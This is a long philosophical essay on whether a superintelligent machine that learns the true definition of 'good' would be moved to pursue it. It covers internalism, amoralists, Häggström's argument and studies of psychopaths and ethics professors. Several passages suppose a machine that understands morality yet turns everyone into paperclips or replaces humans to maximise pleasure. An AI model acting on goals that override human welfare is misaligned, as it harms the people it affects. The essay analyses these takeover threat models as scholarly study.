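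If convergence fails, Smith's definition may still correctly describe what people mean by "desirable", but nothing would be desirable. The machine could accept "good = F" and learn that nothing has F, in which case the definition would give it nothing to pursue. Smith acknowledges that some readers of his book have concluded that nothing is desirable. He does not conclude this himself, because he now hopes to establish a more limited convergence from the nature of agency, without relying on moral intuitions. He also no longer insists that everyone who uses moral words has the concept he analysed, since ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he imagined. This weakens the argument based on how people disagree about holidays.

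### Why should the wishes of an idealised self count?

Even if we knew whose wants to consult, a person could accept that something is good for her by Railton's definition and still wonder whether it is good for her. Connie Rosati raised this difficulty in *Naturalism, Normativity, and the Open Question Argument* (1995), and *In Defense of Naturalism* (2016), a reply to her by a former philosophy student, summarises it.

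Suppose a novelist learns that a fully informed version of herself, who knows in vivid detail what every possible career would be like, would want her to give up writing. She may well ask why she should defer to this other self, since knowing so much may have made it cold or tired of novels. Railton admits that giving people all this information might disturb the wants we were trying to discover, as a measuring instrument can disturb what it measures.

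He answers part of the objection by saying that the idealised self's wishes don't make a thing good. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, and Lonnie-Plus wants him to have them because of those same facts. Lonnie can therefore trust Lonnie-Plus for the sort of reason he would trust a good doctor. This is sensible, but it gives up some of what made the definition attractive. If F consists of those underlying facts, a being could know all of them without thinking about anyone's wishes, and it again becomes easier to imagine that the being doesn't care.

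Railton also says that nobody can close such questions completely, because definitions can't be proved. He offers his definition as a reform of the ordinary notion, to be judged by whether it helps to explain how people behave and whether it connects what is good with what would motivate people who are prepared to examine their wants. This seems a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't show that the novelist is making a mistake. If she isn't, someone can accept the definition and still not know whether to care.

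Lewis defended his own definition more boldly. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes his challenge to critics to explain in detail how some specific thing could be valuable even though we are not disposed to value it. Lewis had no idea how to do this, and took that as a sign that it was impossible. Svavarsdóttir thinks theology could supply the details. She also mentions someone who cares a lot about keeping her surroundings clean and neat but doubts that this has great value. She concludes that Lewis had not shown that his theory captures our ordinary concept of value, though it might be defensible, like Railton's, as a proposal to change that concept.

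It sounds odd to say "I would want this if I were fully rational, but why should I care?", but whether this makes Smith's definition safer depends on what "rational" means. If being fully rational just means wanting what one ought to want, the question no longer seems open, but the definition now explains one normative word with another. The machine would need to know what it ought to want before it could work out what has F. If being fully rational means having complete information and coherent desires, which is closer to what Smith intended, the novelist can still ask her question.

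Frank Jackson (2024) objects that an idealised self may also know too much. A doctor, Jane, has three drugs. She knows that one of A and C would cure her patient and the other would kill him, but not which is which. B would very probably cure him partly. A is in fact the cure, so a fully informed Jane would want to give him A, but Jackson thinks the real Jane ought to give him B. This differs from Rosati's objection, because if Jane found out what her informed self wanted, she would have every reason to go along with it. But a machine that accepted a definition of this kind would often be in Jane's position. It would have to act knowing that the good act was the one its informed self would choose, but not which act that was.

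Svavarsdóttir suggests another way to answer someone who learns what she would be disposed to value and says "So what?" People may ask whether something is valuable just to get the right answer, in which case they should be glad to have an oracle tell them. But they may also ask because they want to think the matter through and find out how they respond to it. The oracle's answer would then be unwelcome, like being told who the murderer is on the first page of a thriller. A person who thinks the matter through may come to care about the thing in the process. The machine in our story doesn't need to go through this process, because it knows that good is F and can work out what people would value without responding to anything as they do.

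## Whether a moral judgement must move the one who makes it

Just before the polls close, you persuade a friend that he morally ought to vote. He then says he is going home to bed. When you ask whether he will vote first, he replies that he knows he ought to but doesn't see why that should motivate him at all. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, expects this answer to baffle us, because we usually judge whether someone really thinks he ought to do something by whether he is at all inclined to do it. The paperclip machine does much the same when it accepts that good is F and goes back to making paperclips. Philosophers disagree about whether the friend or the machine has made a moral judgement.

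### Internalism and externalism

Strong internalism is the view that, necessarily, anyone who makes a moral judgement is motivated to some degree to act on it. It allows no exceptions among people or machines, but the motive can be very weak. A strong internalist can accept that the friend thinks he ought to vote, is slightly motivated to do so, and still goes to bed because he is tired.

Philosophers usually state internalism for judgements about what one ought to do oneself, because many other moral judgements don't seem to come with a motive. Sander's *A Frege-Geach Style Objection to Cognitivist Judgment Internalism* gives the examples "Richard Nixon is evil" and "I should have helped her". Someone can sincerely say either without being inclined to do anything in particular. "F is good" may be another such judgement. To give internalism its best chance, we can suppose that the machine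 also concludes that it ought to bring about some F.

The main argument for strong internalism is that it explains what we expect of one another. In *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, Faraci and McPherson (2017) discuss an example of Michael Smith's. Smith is waiting at home for someone collecting money for famine relief, and a friend convinces him that he should contribute. When the collector knocks, we expect Smith to give something. If he doesn't, we look for a special explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will. We would not be puzzled in the same way if Smith had only come to believe that giving money would help the charity. Strong internalism explains the difference because, on this view, a judgement about what one should do always brings a motive, while an ordinary belief need not. It also explains why, when someone's conduct conflicts with their moral talk, we tend to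 trust the conduct as evidence of what they really think.

Faraci and McPherson point out that this evidence is indirect, because it shows what people believe about moral judgements, and people could be wrong. Even if a motive had accompanied every observed moral judgement, it would not follow that a motive must accompany them all.

Depression seems to be an exception. A mother with postnatal depression may firmly believe that it is wrong to neglect her baby and yet be unable to bring herself to feed the baby regularly. A strong internalist can say that she has a motive too faint for her to notice. Conditional internalists accept that she may have none. They think that people are motivated by their moral judgements if some condition is met, and that she doesn't meet it. The main argument for their view is that it still explains why we expect Smith to give, without denying what seems obvious,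 that the mother can make a moral judgement and not be motivated by it.

Conditional internalists disagree about what the condition is. Smith requires the person to be practically rational. Others say that she must be psychologically normal, where "normal" doesn't just mean "like most people". Faraci and McPherson explain the idea with a man who grows up without any ethical concepts and then joins a society that has them. He learns to follow and join conversations about what people ought to do, but he never feels any inclination to do what he says he ought to do. He may seem to be only imitating the others. The depressed mother seems less like an imitator, because she had the usual motives before she became ill. If the paperclip machine has never had any inclination towards what it calls good, it is more like the man than the mother.

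Another version of conditional internalism concerns whole communities. Faraci and McPherson imagine a planet, Anethicalia, where people speak a language almost exactly like English. They say they "ought" to save the dying and look after their children, but nobody has any inclination to do so. Some philosophers think that "ought" in this language cannot mean what it means in ours. They can still allow that one unmoved person in a community like ours makes genuine moral judgements, because the people around him are generally moved by theirs. A machine that learned the word "good" from human beings might be in this person's position, genuinely judging that F is good but having no motive to pursue it.

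A similar proposal takes into account the rest of the person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has spent twenty years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. She decides that she has done enough and loses all inclination to continue, though she still thinks she ought to. Some internalists count her present judgement as a moral one because her earlier judgements motivated her. That reason does not apply to the paperclip machine, which has never been motivated by a moral judgement.

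Bromwich objects that internalists who make these concessions hardly differ from their opponents, the externalists. Externalists hold that someone can make a moral judgement without any motivation to act on it, so any link between judgement and motivation is contingent. They then have to explain why the link is so reliable. David Brink thought the explanation might be a widespread human trait such as sympathy. In that case, he wrote, moral motivation could be "widespread and predictable" without being necessary.

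Faraci and McPherson suggest that externalists can also appeal to a variety of motives. Most people care about particular friends and relatives, feel some kindness and respect for others, and want to be able to justify what they do. These motives usually, but not always, favour what people think they ought to do. For instance, vegan philosophers often meet people who say they are convinced they ought to be vegan but aren't motivated. The philosophers tend to believe them, because it is hard to feel much about distant animals while drinking a glass of milk. If externalists are right, the machine's moral judgement would not motivate it unless it also had something like kindness, respect or a wish to justify itself. Nothing in the story gives it any of these.

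### The amoralist

Externalists rely heavily on the amoralist, a person who appears to make moral judgements but is not moved by them at all. Brink argued in 1989 that we can imagine someone who regards certain demands as really moral, not just as what other people call moral, yet is unmoved by them. If such a person is possible, strong internalism is false.

Bromwich retells an example by Sigrún Svavarsdóttir. Virginia has put her social position at risk to help a stranger who is being persecuted for his politics. She meets Patrick, who could help another such stranger at no apparent risk to himself. Patrick agrees that he has a moral obligation to help and that helping would be a blow against an enormous injustice. He says he can't be bothered, and he never shows any regret. Patrick is honest to the point of rudeness and has nothing to gain by deceiving Virginia. If pressed, he can discuss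 moral questions intelligently and at length.

R. M. Hare replied to such examples that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas. A traveller may write that in a certain town "justice" involves a great many public beatings. She is reporting what the townspeople call just, not calling the beatings just herself. Similarly, when Patrick says that he ought to help, he may mean only that people like Virginia say he ought to.

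Hare's reply is plausible for someone who merely repeats the opinions of others, but Patrick seems to form his own opinions about controversial policies. Richard Joyce's example of Eugenie, a character from the Marquis de Sade, is even harder for Hare to explain. She is well brought up and has an unusually sensitive moral sense until some libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and debauchery wicked, but charity now repels her. She trusts her own moral judgement even when everybody else disagrees with it, so she can't just be reporting theirs. Nor could a machine just be reporting human opinion if it discovered "good = F" for itself and used it to correct that opinion. Hare might answer that the machine uses "good" to mean what people would call good if they made no mistakes. This would save his reply, but the inverted-commas sense of "good" would then include a great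 deal of ethics.

The other common reply is that the amoralist lacks full command of moral concepts. Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has a reliable way of telling which things are red. Many philosophers would deny that the blind person has the concept of red, because they think having it includes being able to have the right visual experiences. Perhaps having the concept of good similarly includes being drawn to what one thinks is good.

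Bromwich supports this reply with an example from Tyler Burge that doesn't depend on any special feature of colours or morality. Albert picks out sofas as reliably as anyone, but he believes that they are works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse under a person's weight, and that our memories of sitting on them are largely delusions. He applies the word "sofa" to the right things without understanding what a sofa is. Bromwich concludes that the amoralist's skill in applying "good" and "right" doesn't prove that he understands them.

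This is a fair point about what skill proves, but Albert's misunderstanding is a matter of false beliefs, which he would reveal as soon as he talked about furniture. Bromwich acknowledges that an amoralist may say nothing odd about morality and seems to lack only a disposition to act. She says internalists need a further theory of what moral judgements are to count this as a failure to judge. She offers her argument as a defence of internalism against the amoralist, not as a proof of it.

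Sander argues against internalism using a conditional thought instead of an amoralist. A woman wondering whether to join a war could think, "If it is right for me to fight, then it is right for me to kill," without any inclination to fight. If she later decides that it is right for her to fight, she can validly conclude that it is right for her to kill, which requires "right" to mean the same in her decision as in her earlier thought. So being motivated doesn't seem to be part of what "right" means. Sander adapts this argument from a well-known objection to noncognitivism, and claims only that internalists who make motivation part of the meaning of moral words face the same difficulty.

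Sander also offers an explanation for why the friend on election day sounds so odd. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" is odd, although both halves could be true, because telling people that it is raining normally conveys that we believe it. Telling people that we ought to vote may similarly convey that we have some inclination to do so, even if that inclination is not part of the judgement. If Sander is right, our bafflement is not good evidence for internalism.

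### Häggström's argument

Internalism might seem to guarantee that a sufficiently intelligent machine would behave well. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström discussed moral realism as a possible weakness in the standard account of what such machines would want. He set out the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

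Häggström considers a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win games of Go. It may well work out that killing everybody would involve a great many violations of the Ten Commandments. But it cares about Go and not about the commandments, so he would not expect this to stop it. The situation could be different if three claims were all true:

1. There are objective moral truths. This is a form of moral realism.

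2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.

3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. This is a form of internalism.

If the objective truths were the Ten Commandments, the machine would learn this and give up any plan to kill people. The paperclip machine would also have to give up its goal, unless filling the world with paperclips were morally right.

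Häggström calls the combination of these claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it, but admits that if it were true it would undermine one of his own arguments. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a brilliant paperclip machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that did this could never have had paperclips as its final goal, and that its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have making paperclips as a fixed final goal, and the three claims together imply that a sufficiently intelligent machine can't.

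Even if all three claims were true, the machine might not be safe for us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the case in which morality requires us to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains don't produce pleasure very efficiently, so a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something that produces it more efficiently.

Many specialists accept some of the argument's assumptions. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of those working on the nature of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 25.88% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and 11.40% gave another answer. They were more evenly divided on motivation, with 41.18% for internalism, 44.80% for externalism and 16.74% for something else. The survey had no question on whether moral truths can be known, but Dung thinks few philosophers now doubt that they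 can be, if they exist.

If opinions about realism and internalism were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists. Many of the internalists accept only a conditional form of internalism, which is enough for Häggström's argument only if the machine meets the condition.

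Häggström's third claim is also stronger than strong internalism. It requires that an agent that knows the moral truth will act on it, but strong internalism guarantees only that the agent will have some motive to do so, however weak. Dung nevertheless grants strong internalism for the sake of argument, and argues that it would not help even if the motives were strong enough to make the agent act.

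### What counts as judging

Dung takes strong internalism to be a claim about when we can correctly say that someone makes a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral judgements cause. Suppose a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for this and implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung does not find comforting.

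Faraci and McPherson illustrate the point with Jon Tresan's example of a "Tuesday belief", which is any belief that someone holds on a Tuesday. Necessarily, whoever has a Tuesday belief has it on a Tuesday, but believing something doesn't make it Tuesday. At midnight, the belief stops being a Tuesday belief. "Moral judgement" could work the same way if an ordinary belief about what is good counted as a moral judgement only while a motive accompanied it. Strong internalism would then be true, but a machine could still hold the belief without the motive.

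Not all internalists would accept this comparison. Some think that moral beliefs motivate by their nature, and not because we refuse to call a belief moral unless it motivates. On their view, if the machine believed that it ought to promote F, it would be motivated to do so. But Häggström's argument also needs intelligence to guarantee that the machine will have this belief. The argument seems to work only because it switches between two senses of "know". In the first sense, the machine knows what is good if it can correctly answer every question about what is good. Intelligence may guarantee that it can do this, but internalism does not say that everyone who can is motivated. In the second sense, knowing what is good also requires a judgement that moves the machine. Internalism then does supply the motive, but we no longer have any reason to think that every superintelligence must know what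 is good.

Researchers who study machines often use "moral judgement" as an externalist would. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of language-model skills, defines moral judgement as how well a model assigns appropriate moral labels to situations. It lists moral motivation separately, as consistency between the principles a model states and its outputs. A model could therefore score highly for judgement and badly for motivation. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* notes an even looser use in machine ethics, where "moral judgment" can mean any morally significant output, such as a risk score. A strong internalist could object to these uses, but correcting the terminology would not improve any of the systems' behaviour.

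### Whether the unmoved machine lacks an ability

Dung's reply seems to leave the machine unable to understand something that human beings can. If nobody fully grasps what "good" means without being drawn to what is good, then the unmoved machine doesn't fully grasp it, although human beings do. But a superintelligence is supposed to be far better than we are in practically every field, surely including ethics, so an unmoved machine would not be a superintelligence. John McDowell and Margaret Little held views that support this objection. They thought a virtuous person sees her situation in the light of a fuller understanding of how to live, and that someone unmoved by the situation has failed to understand something.

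We can test the objection by giving the machine a substitute for the concept of good, called G, which applies to exactly the things that are good, in familiar cases and in new ones. The machine can work out what is G because it knows that good things are those that have F. It also knows that people are talking about G when they discuss what is good, and that they tend to be drawn to things they think are G. It uses all this to predict whom they will praise, what they will feel guilty about and which appeals will persuade them to give money. G differs from our concept only in that thinking something is G does not incline the machine towards it.

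It is hard to find a task that this machine would do worse than a machine with the full concept. Both could advise a hospital on which patients to treat first, find the mistake in a bad argument about punishment, or foresee that a new law would strike people as unjust. Unlike Albert, this machine has no false beliefs that a conversation could expose. The two machines would differ if they had to decide for themselves what to do with a spare factory, but that is a difference in their final goals, which Bostrom's notion of intelligence does not count as abilities.

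Smith's example of the blind woman suggests that the machine's understanding might still have a real gap. She may not know what red looks like, however good her instruments are, and the machine may not know what it is like to be drawn to something because it is good. But this gap would not prevent the machine from outwitting us, any more than blindness prevents a physicist from designing a laser. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also allows for such a gap, because it requires superiority in practically every field rather than in all of them. Anyone who insists that a superintelligence must have no gaps can refuse to call the machine one, but this would be another change of label and would not make the machine less dangerous.

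Someone might also doubt that a machine could have G without caring about anything good. McDowell's followers might say that no formula covers every case, and that only a person who cares about kindness can reliably recognise it in unfamiliar circumstances. Our story avoids this difficulty by assuming that F can be described without moral words. Even without a formula, the machine might predict how a kind person would respond and classify the case that way, as a gentle novelist can work out what a cruel character would do next. If this always failed, and only systems that cared about good things could learn to recognise them, the substitute concept would be impossible in practice. But that would be a discovery about how minds learn, and it would not follow from the claim that unmoved agents don't count as making moral judgements.

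### If moral judgements are attitudes or plans

Noncognitivists think that to judge something good is to favour it. If so, anyone who makes the judgement already has a motive. Allan Gibbard develops this idea by treating the question of what one ought to do as the question of what to do, so that concluding I ought to vote is roughly the same as planning to vote. Faraci and McPherson attribute to Gibbard the claim that someone who really judges that she ought to do something, and is "of one mind" about it, will try to do it. They note that this claim can seem too strong because it appears to rule out weakness of will. Other noncognitivists are more cautious. Michael Ridge, for example, thinks that general plans usually motivate people but don't have to.

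If a view like Gibbard's is right, accepting "good = F" in the full sense includes a motive, because it means favouring F or planning to pursue F when there is an opportunity. A machine that accepted the definition in this sense but had no inclination at all towards F would be impossible, or at least very confused.

If a motive is anything that actually inclines an agent to act, an intention to produce F is a motive, whether or not the machine feels anything. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, uses "motivation" more narrowly, for desires, drives and similar impulses, and argues that an artificial agent could intend to act on its moral judgements even if those judgements did not motivate it. Someone can likewise intend to keep a promise out of duty while having very little desire to.

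But no amount of factual knowledge would compel the machine to adopt such a plan. It could know everything about F and about how people use the word "good" and still plan only to make paperclips. Adding that the definition is true doesn't help. Häggström reports Simon Blackburn's remark that "it is true that" adds nothing in "It is true that it is raining". If the phrase adds nothing in ethics either, then we only express our acceptance of "good = F" when we call it true. The machine can understand that we accept the definition without accepting it too.

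In *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, Eggers (2015) shows that the argument for noncognitivism from internalism and the Humean theory of motivation depends on what kind of claim the Humean theory is. If the theory only describes how human psychology happens to work, we can conclude that human moral judgements are not just beliefs, but not that moral judgements could never be just beliefs. Sinhababu defends the theory only in this limited form. Internalism and his version of the theory would therefore give us no reason to deny that an artificial agent's moral judgements could be beliefs that moved it to act.

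## Studies of people who know what is right and are not moved

Patrick and Eugenie are invented characters, so an internalist can say that nobody could really be like them. Real people who knew right from wrong and felt no inclination to do right would be harder to dismiss. Philosophers have looked for such people among criminals with psychopathy, patients with brain damage, and other philosophers.

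To refute strong internalism, a study has to show that a person sincerely judges an act to be wrong and that this judgement gives her no motive at all to avoid it. Strong internalists allow the motive to be very weak, so bad behaviour doesn't show that it is absent. A person could also score highly on a test of moral knowledge just by knowing what other people think, so a high score doesn't show that her judgement is sincere.

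### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy typically lack empathy and guilt, deceive others easily and have poor impulse control. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether they can distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. For example, wearing pyjamas to a restaurant breaks a convention, while hitting a waiter breaks a moral rule. Most people, including young children, think that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the restaurant allowed it, but that hitting the waiter would be wrong even if the restaurant allowed it.

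Blair compared ten psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals with ten other patients. The psychopathic patients distinguished much less between moral and conventional rules, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Surprisingly, they treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, rather than treating moral wrongs such as hitting people as breaches of convention. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show the staff how well they had learned the rules.

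Blair's result would be consistent with internalism. If people with abnormal motives also have an abnormal idea of what makes something wrong, they may only be repeating what others call wrong, as Hare said of the amoralist.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave a modified version of the test to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy (*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, 2012). They told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others. In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that this instruction also made the test easier. He points out that intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the prisoners' answers, and that those with the most marked emotional deficits did worse. An intelligent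 prisoner may be able to sort the acts correctly by noticing how other people use the word "wrong". The paperclip machine could likewise sort them correctly using its substitute for the concept of good.

The best-known study on the other side is Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser's *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They presented 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men, all in the Netherlands. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In another, flipping a switch will divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. All three groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push the man, and they did not differ significantly from one another. They concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care about them.

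This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. With only 14 psychopathic men, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas about harming one person to help others, these men were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to approve of the harm. A more serious problem is that Cima and colleagues asked "Would you…?", which is about what someone would do. A man who thought it wrong to push a stranger off a bridge but didn't care could truthfully answer yes. If psychopaths judge as other people do but don't care, we should expect them to answer this question differently from other people.

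Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 French students whether they would do the act described in a dilemma and whether the act was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but they were no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. This is closer to the evidence an externalist needs, because it separates what people judge from what they say they would do. But these were ordinary students making imaginary choices, and someone who is more willing to do what they consider unacceptable may still have some motive against it.

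*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. Some used dilemmas like those above, and others asked people which reasons mattered most to a moral decision, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, although this difference could be due to chance.

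Even the small correlation may not reflect a failure to understand morality. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to kill one person to save several as unusual, but a utilitarian would call it right. Most samples were of students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires about their own personalities, and few were of offenders. The analysis also left out studies of the distinction between moral and conventional rules, so it does not settle the disagreement about Blair's result.

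Psychopathy may affect some moral judgements more than others. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) found in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* that more selfish and manipulative undergraduates gave somewhat less weight to general moral principles (a correlation of −0.29). *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports three studies of members of the public, in which psychopathic traits affected judgements about frightening people but had little effect on judgements about physically hurting them. A test limited to killing and injury might therefore make a psychopath's moral judgement look more normal than it is.

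Some people high in psychopathy may simply disagree with the rest of us about what is wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment in which some American participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy affects people's own standards as well as their understanding of society's. If a man knows that society condemns fraud but sees nothing wrong with it himself, he can commit fraud without hesitation and still be acting consistently with his own judgement. He is therefore not an amoralist, and his behaviour is compatible with strong internalism.

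None of these studies shows that a psychopath who judges an act to be wrong has no motive to avoid it. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) cites evidence that psychopathic people find moral conflicts less unpleasant than others do, but they may still have some motive. A psychopath who steals may have been slightly reluctant but unable to resist. Conditional internalists can even accept that he had no motive at all, as they can with the mother with postnatal depression.

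### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The philosopher Adina Roskies thought that some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, were a better counterexample. People who injure this region as adults often keep their intelligence, memory and language, but start to make terrible decisions about money, work and other people. One such patient, whom researchers call EVR, had a brain tumour removed in his thirties. He later did well on a test of moral reasoning, even as his marriage and finances fell apart.

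In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), Roskies argued that these patients make moral judgements but are not moved by them. They learned what "wrong" means in the usual way before their injuries, and they still use the word correctly and reason well with it, so it is hard to say that they never had the concept, as one might say of a lifelong psychopath. Roskies based the claim that they lack motivation on their behaviour and a physical test. Most people sweat a little when they see an emotionally disturbing picture, which makes their skin conduct electricity slightly better, but these patients did not show this response. Roskies also argued that internalists could not defend their claim by limiting it to people who are "practically rational". If being practically rational just means being moved by one's judgements, the limited claim is trivial.

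Michael Cholbi replied to Roskies in 2006 that we decide what people believe partly by what they do, so a patient's words alone may not show that he believes an act is wrong. Roskies answered that the patients' intact knowledge and reasoning are good evidence of moral beliefs. In 2008 Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine pointed out that the tests mostly ask what somebody in a story should do. A patient might answer such questions perfectly without concluding that he himself ought to do something now. The neurologist Antonio Damasio reported that a patient he called Elliot could list many sensible ways to deal with a social problem, but then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

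The patients' moral judgements may not be entirely normal either. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave six of them a set of dilemmas and found them unusually willing to approve of harming someone directly to save more people, for instance by pushing him off the footbridge.

The evidence that these patients lack motivation is also indirect. The skin response is a sign of emotional arousal, and a person can be motivated without it, as when someone visits a sick aunt out of duty. In a 1990 study by Damasio and colleagues, the skin response was missing when patients only looked at the pictures but appeared when they had to describe them aloud. Perhaps the patients can respond to what matters but often don't unless something directs their attention to it.

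The patients ruin their own finances as readily as they let other people down, which suggests that they have difficulty acting on any conclusion about what to do, not only moral ones. A conditional internalist can call this a failure of practical rationality without making the internalist claim trivial, because we can observe it in decisions unrelated to morality. It also makes the patients a poor model for the paperclip machine. The machine has no difficulty acting on its conclusions about wire and electricity, so if it isn't moved by its conclusion that F is good, a general difficulty in acting on conclusions can't be the reason.

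### What ethicists say and what they do

Professors of ethics spend their working lives on moral questions, and most of them have normal emotions and self-control. If moral knowledge strongly motivates people, we might expect ethicists to behave better than other professors.

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, all in the United States. They asked about voting, giving to charity, eating meat, answering students' emails and several other matters. For some of these, they could compare the answers with records of what people had done. The ethicists held stricter opinions on some of the questions, but they did not clearly behave better than both other groups on any of them.

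About 60% of the ethicists said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other departments. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other departments. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions. Meat was the exception, as these ethicists both disapproved of eating it more and reported eating less of it than the other professors did.

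These surveys provide little evidence for or against strong internalism. An ethicist who orders a steak may feel some reluctance, and that would be enough of a motive. Comparing groups also doesn't show whether any particular person acted against her own judgement. The surveys are more relevant to the last step from the definition to the pursuit of F, where the motive has to be strong enough to govern what the agent does. Ethicists have thought about morality more than almost anyone, yet the motive often seems too weak to change what they eat.

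### Whether people think an unmoved person really believes

Whatever an experiment finds, a determined internalist can say that an unmoved person didn't really judge the act to be wrong. Some philosophers have asked people questions to find out whether they ordinarily use words like "believe" this way.

In 2002, Shaun Nichols asked students about John, a psychopathic criminal who has hurt and killed people for their money. John says that he knows it is wrong to hurt others but doesn't care whether he does wrong. A large majority of the students said that John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* (2013), Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund asked people without philosophical training about characters who lacked moral motivation. The answers gave surprisingly little support to the best-known forms of internalism.

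In *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* (2015), Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues tried to repeat Nichols's study and could not reproduce his large majority. They suspected that his question was part of the problem, because someone can understand that an act is wrong just by knowing how morality classifies it. When they asked instead whether an unmoved person believed the act to be wrong, people were less willing to say yes. They concluded that most of their participants probably had a somewhat internalist idea of moral belief.

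People might therefore say that the paperclip machine understands that F is good but doesn't believe it. Knowing this would help us interpret what people say about machines, but it concerns how people use words and doesn't help us predict what the machine will do.

### Whether people expect an intelligent machine to be moral

Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine experiments, with 3,895 participants, on what people think intelligence would do to a machine's motives. In one, 362 British adults read about either a man called Tom or a computer system called OmegaAI. Each started with very low intelligence and then became superhumanly intelligent, Tom through a new pill and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. Participants had to understand intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they might be, which is close to Bostrom's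 sense of the word.

After the change, participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to know much more about moral norms and to be better at predicting which actions would have bad results, which is reasonable. But they also expected both to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, although nothing in the story suggested this. The effect on expected moral motivation was nearly twice as large for OmegaAI (1.07 on a standard measure of effect size) as for Tom (0.56).

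Participants may have thought that anyone who knows what is good will want it, but another of the experiments suggests a simpler explanation. When a machine had become more moral, people inferred that it had also become more intelligent, so they may just assume that good qualities go together, as people tend to do when they judge one another. In the last experiment, 365 participants were asked directly how the increase in intelligence would change Tom or OmegaAI. On average, they expected either one to become more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

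Myers and Everett do not present these expectations as evidence about machines. They suggest that intelligence and morality may be causally connected in humans because of our evolutionary history, and that people may be wrongly extending this connection to machines.

### From people to machines

Strong internalism is a claim about every possible agent, so a human counterexample would refute it for machines too. But even if every human who ever made a moral judgement had been moved by it, a machine might not be.

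People have social motives before they have any moral opinions. A small child wants her parents' approval and is upset when another child cries, so by the time she learns that hitting is wrong, she already has several reasons of her own not to do it. When adults are moved by their moral judgements, we can't easily tell whether the judgement moves them by itself or with the help of motives like these. A machine that had only a correct definition of good would lack such motives. We could try to give it some, but they would come from us, not from its knowledge of what is good.

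The same problem affects attempts to extrapolate from human progress. The economist Scott Sumner has suggested that more intelligent agents tend to be more ethical, and is cautiously optimistic that this will hold for machines more intelligent than us. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a reply on an internet forum, doubts that the human trend is very reassuring. If people became kinder as they became better informed, their knowledge may have been guiding sympathies they already had.

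Psychopaths lack some of these sympathies, and their moral indifference is the closest human match to the machine's, but they are an imperfect model for it. They still want money, comfort and status, and fear of prison gives them a motive to avoid many of the acts they call wrong. Their poor self-control also makes many of them bad at pursuing their own aims, and we shouldn't expect a paperclip machine to be impulsive just because its moral indifference resembles theirs.

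A machine might also be better than people at acting on a moral motive. An ethicist who thinks it wrong to eat meat has to contend with hunger, habit and what her friends are eating. A machine with a mild preference for F and no preference against it could act on that preference every time. The paperclip machine has a competing goal, so the strength of its moral motive would matter, as it does for people.

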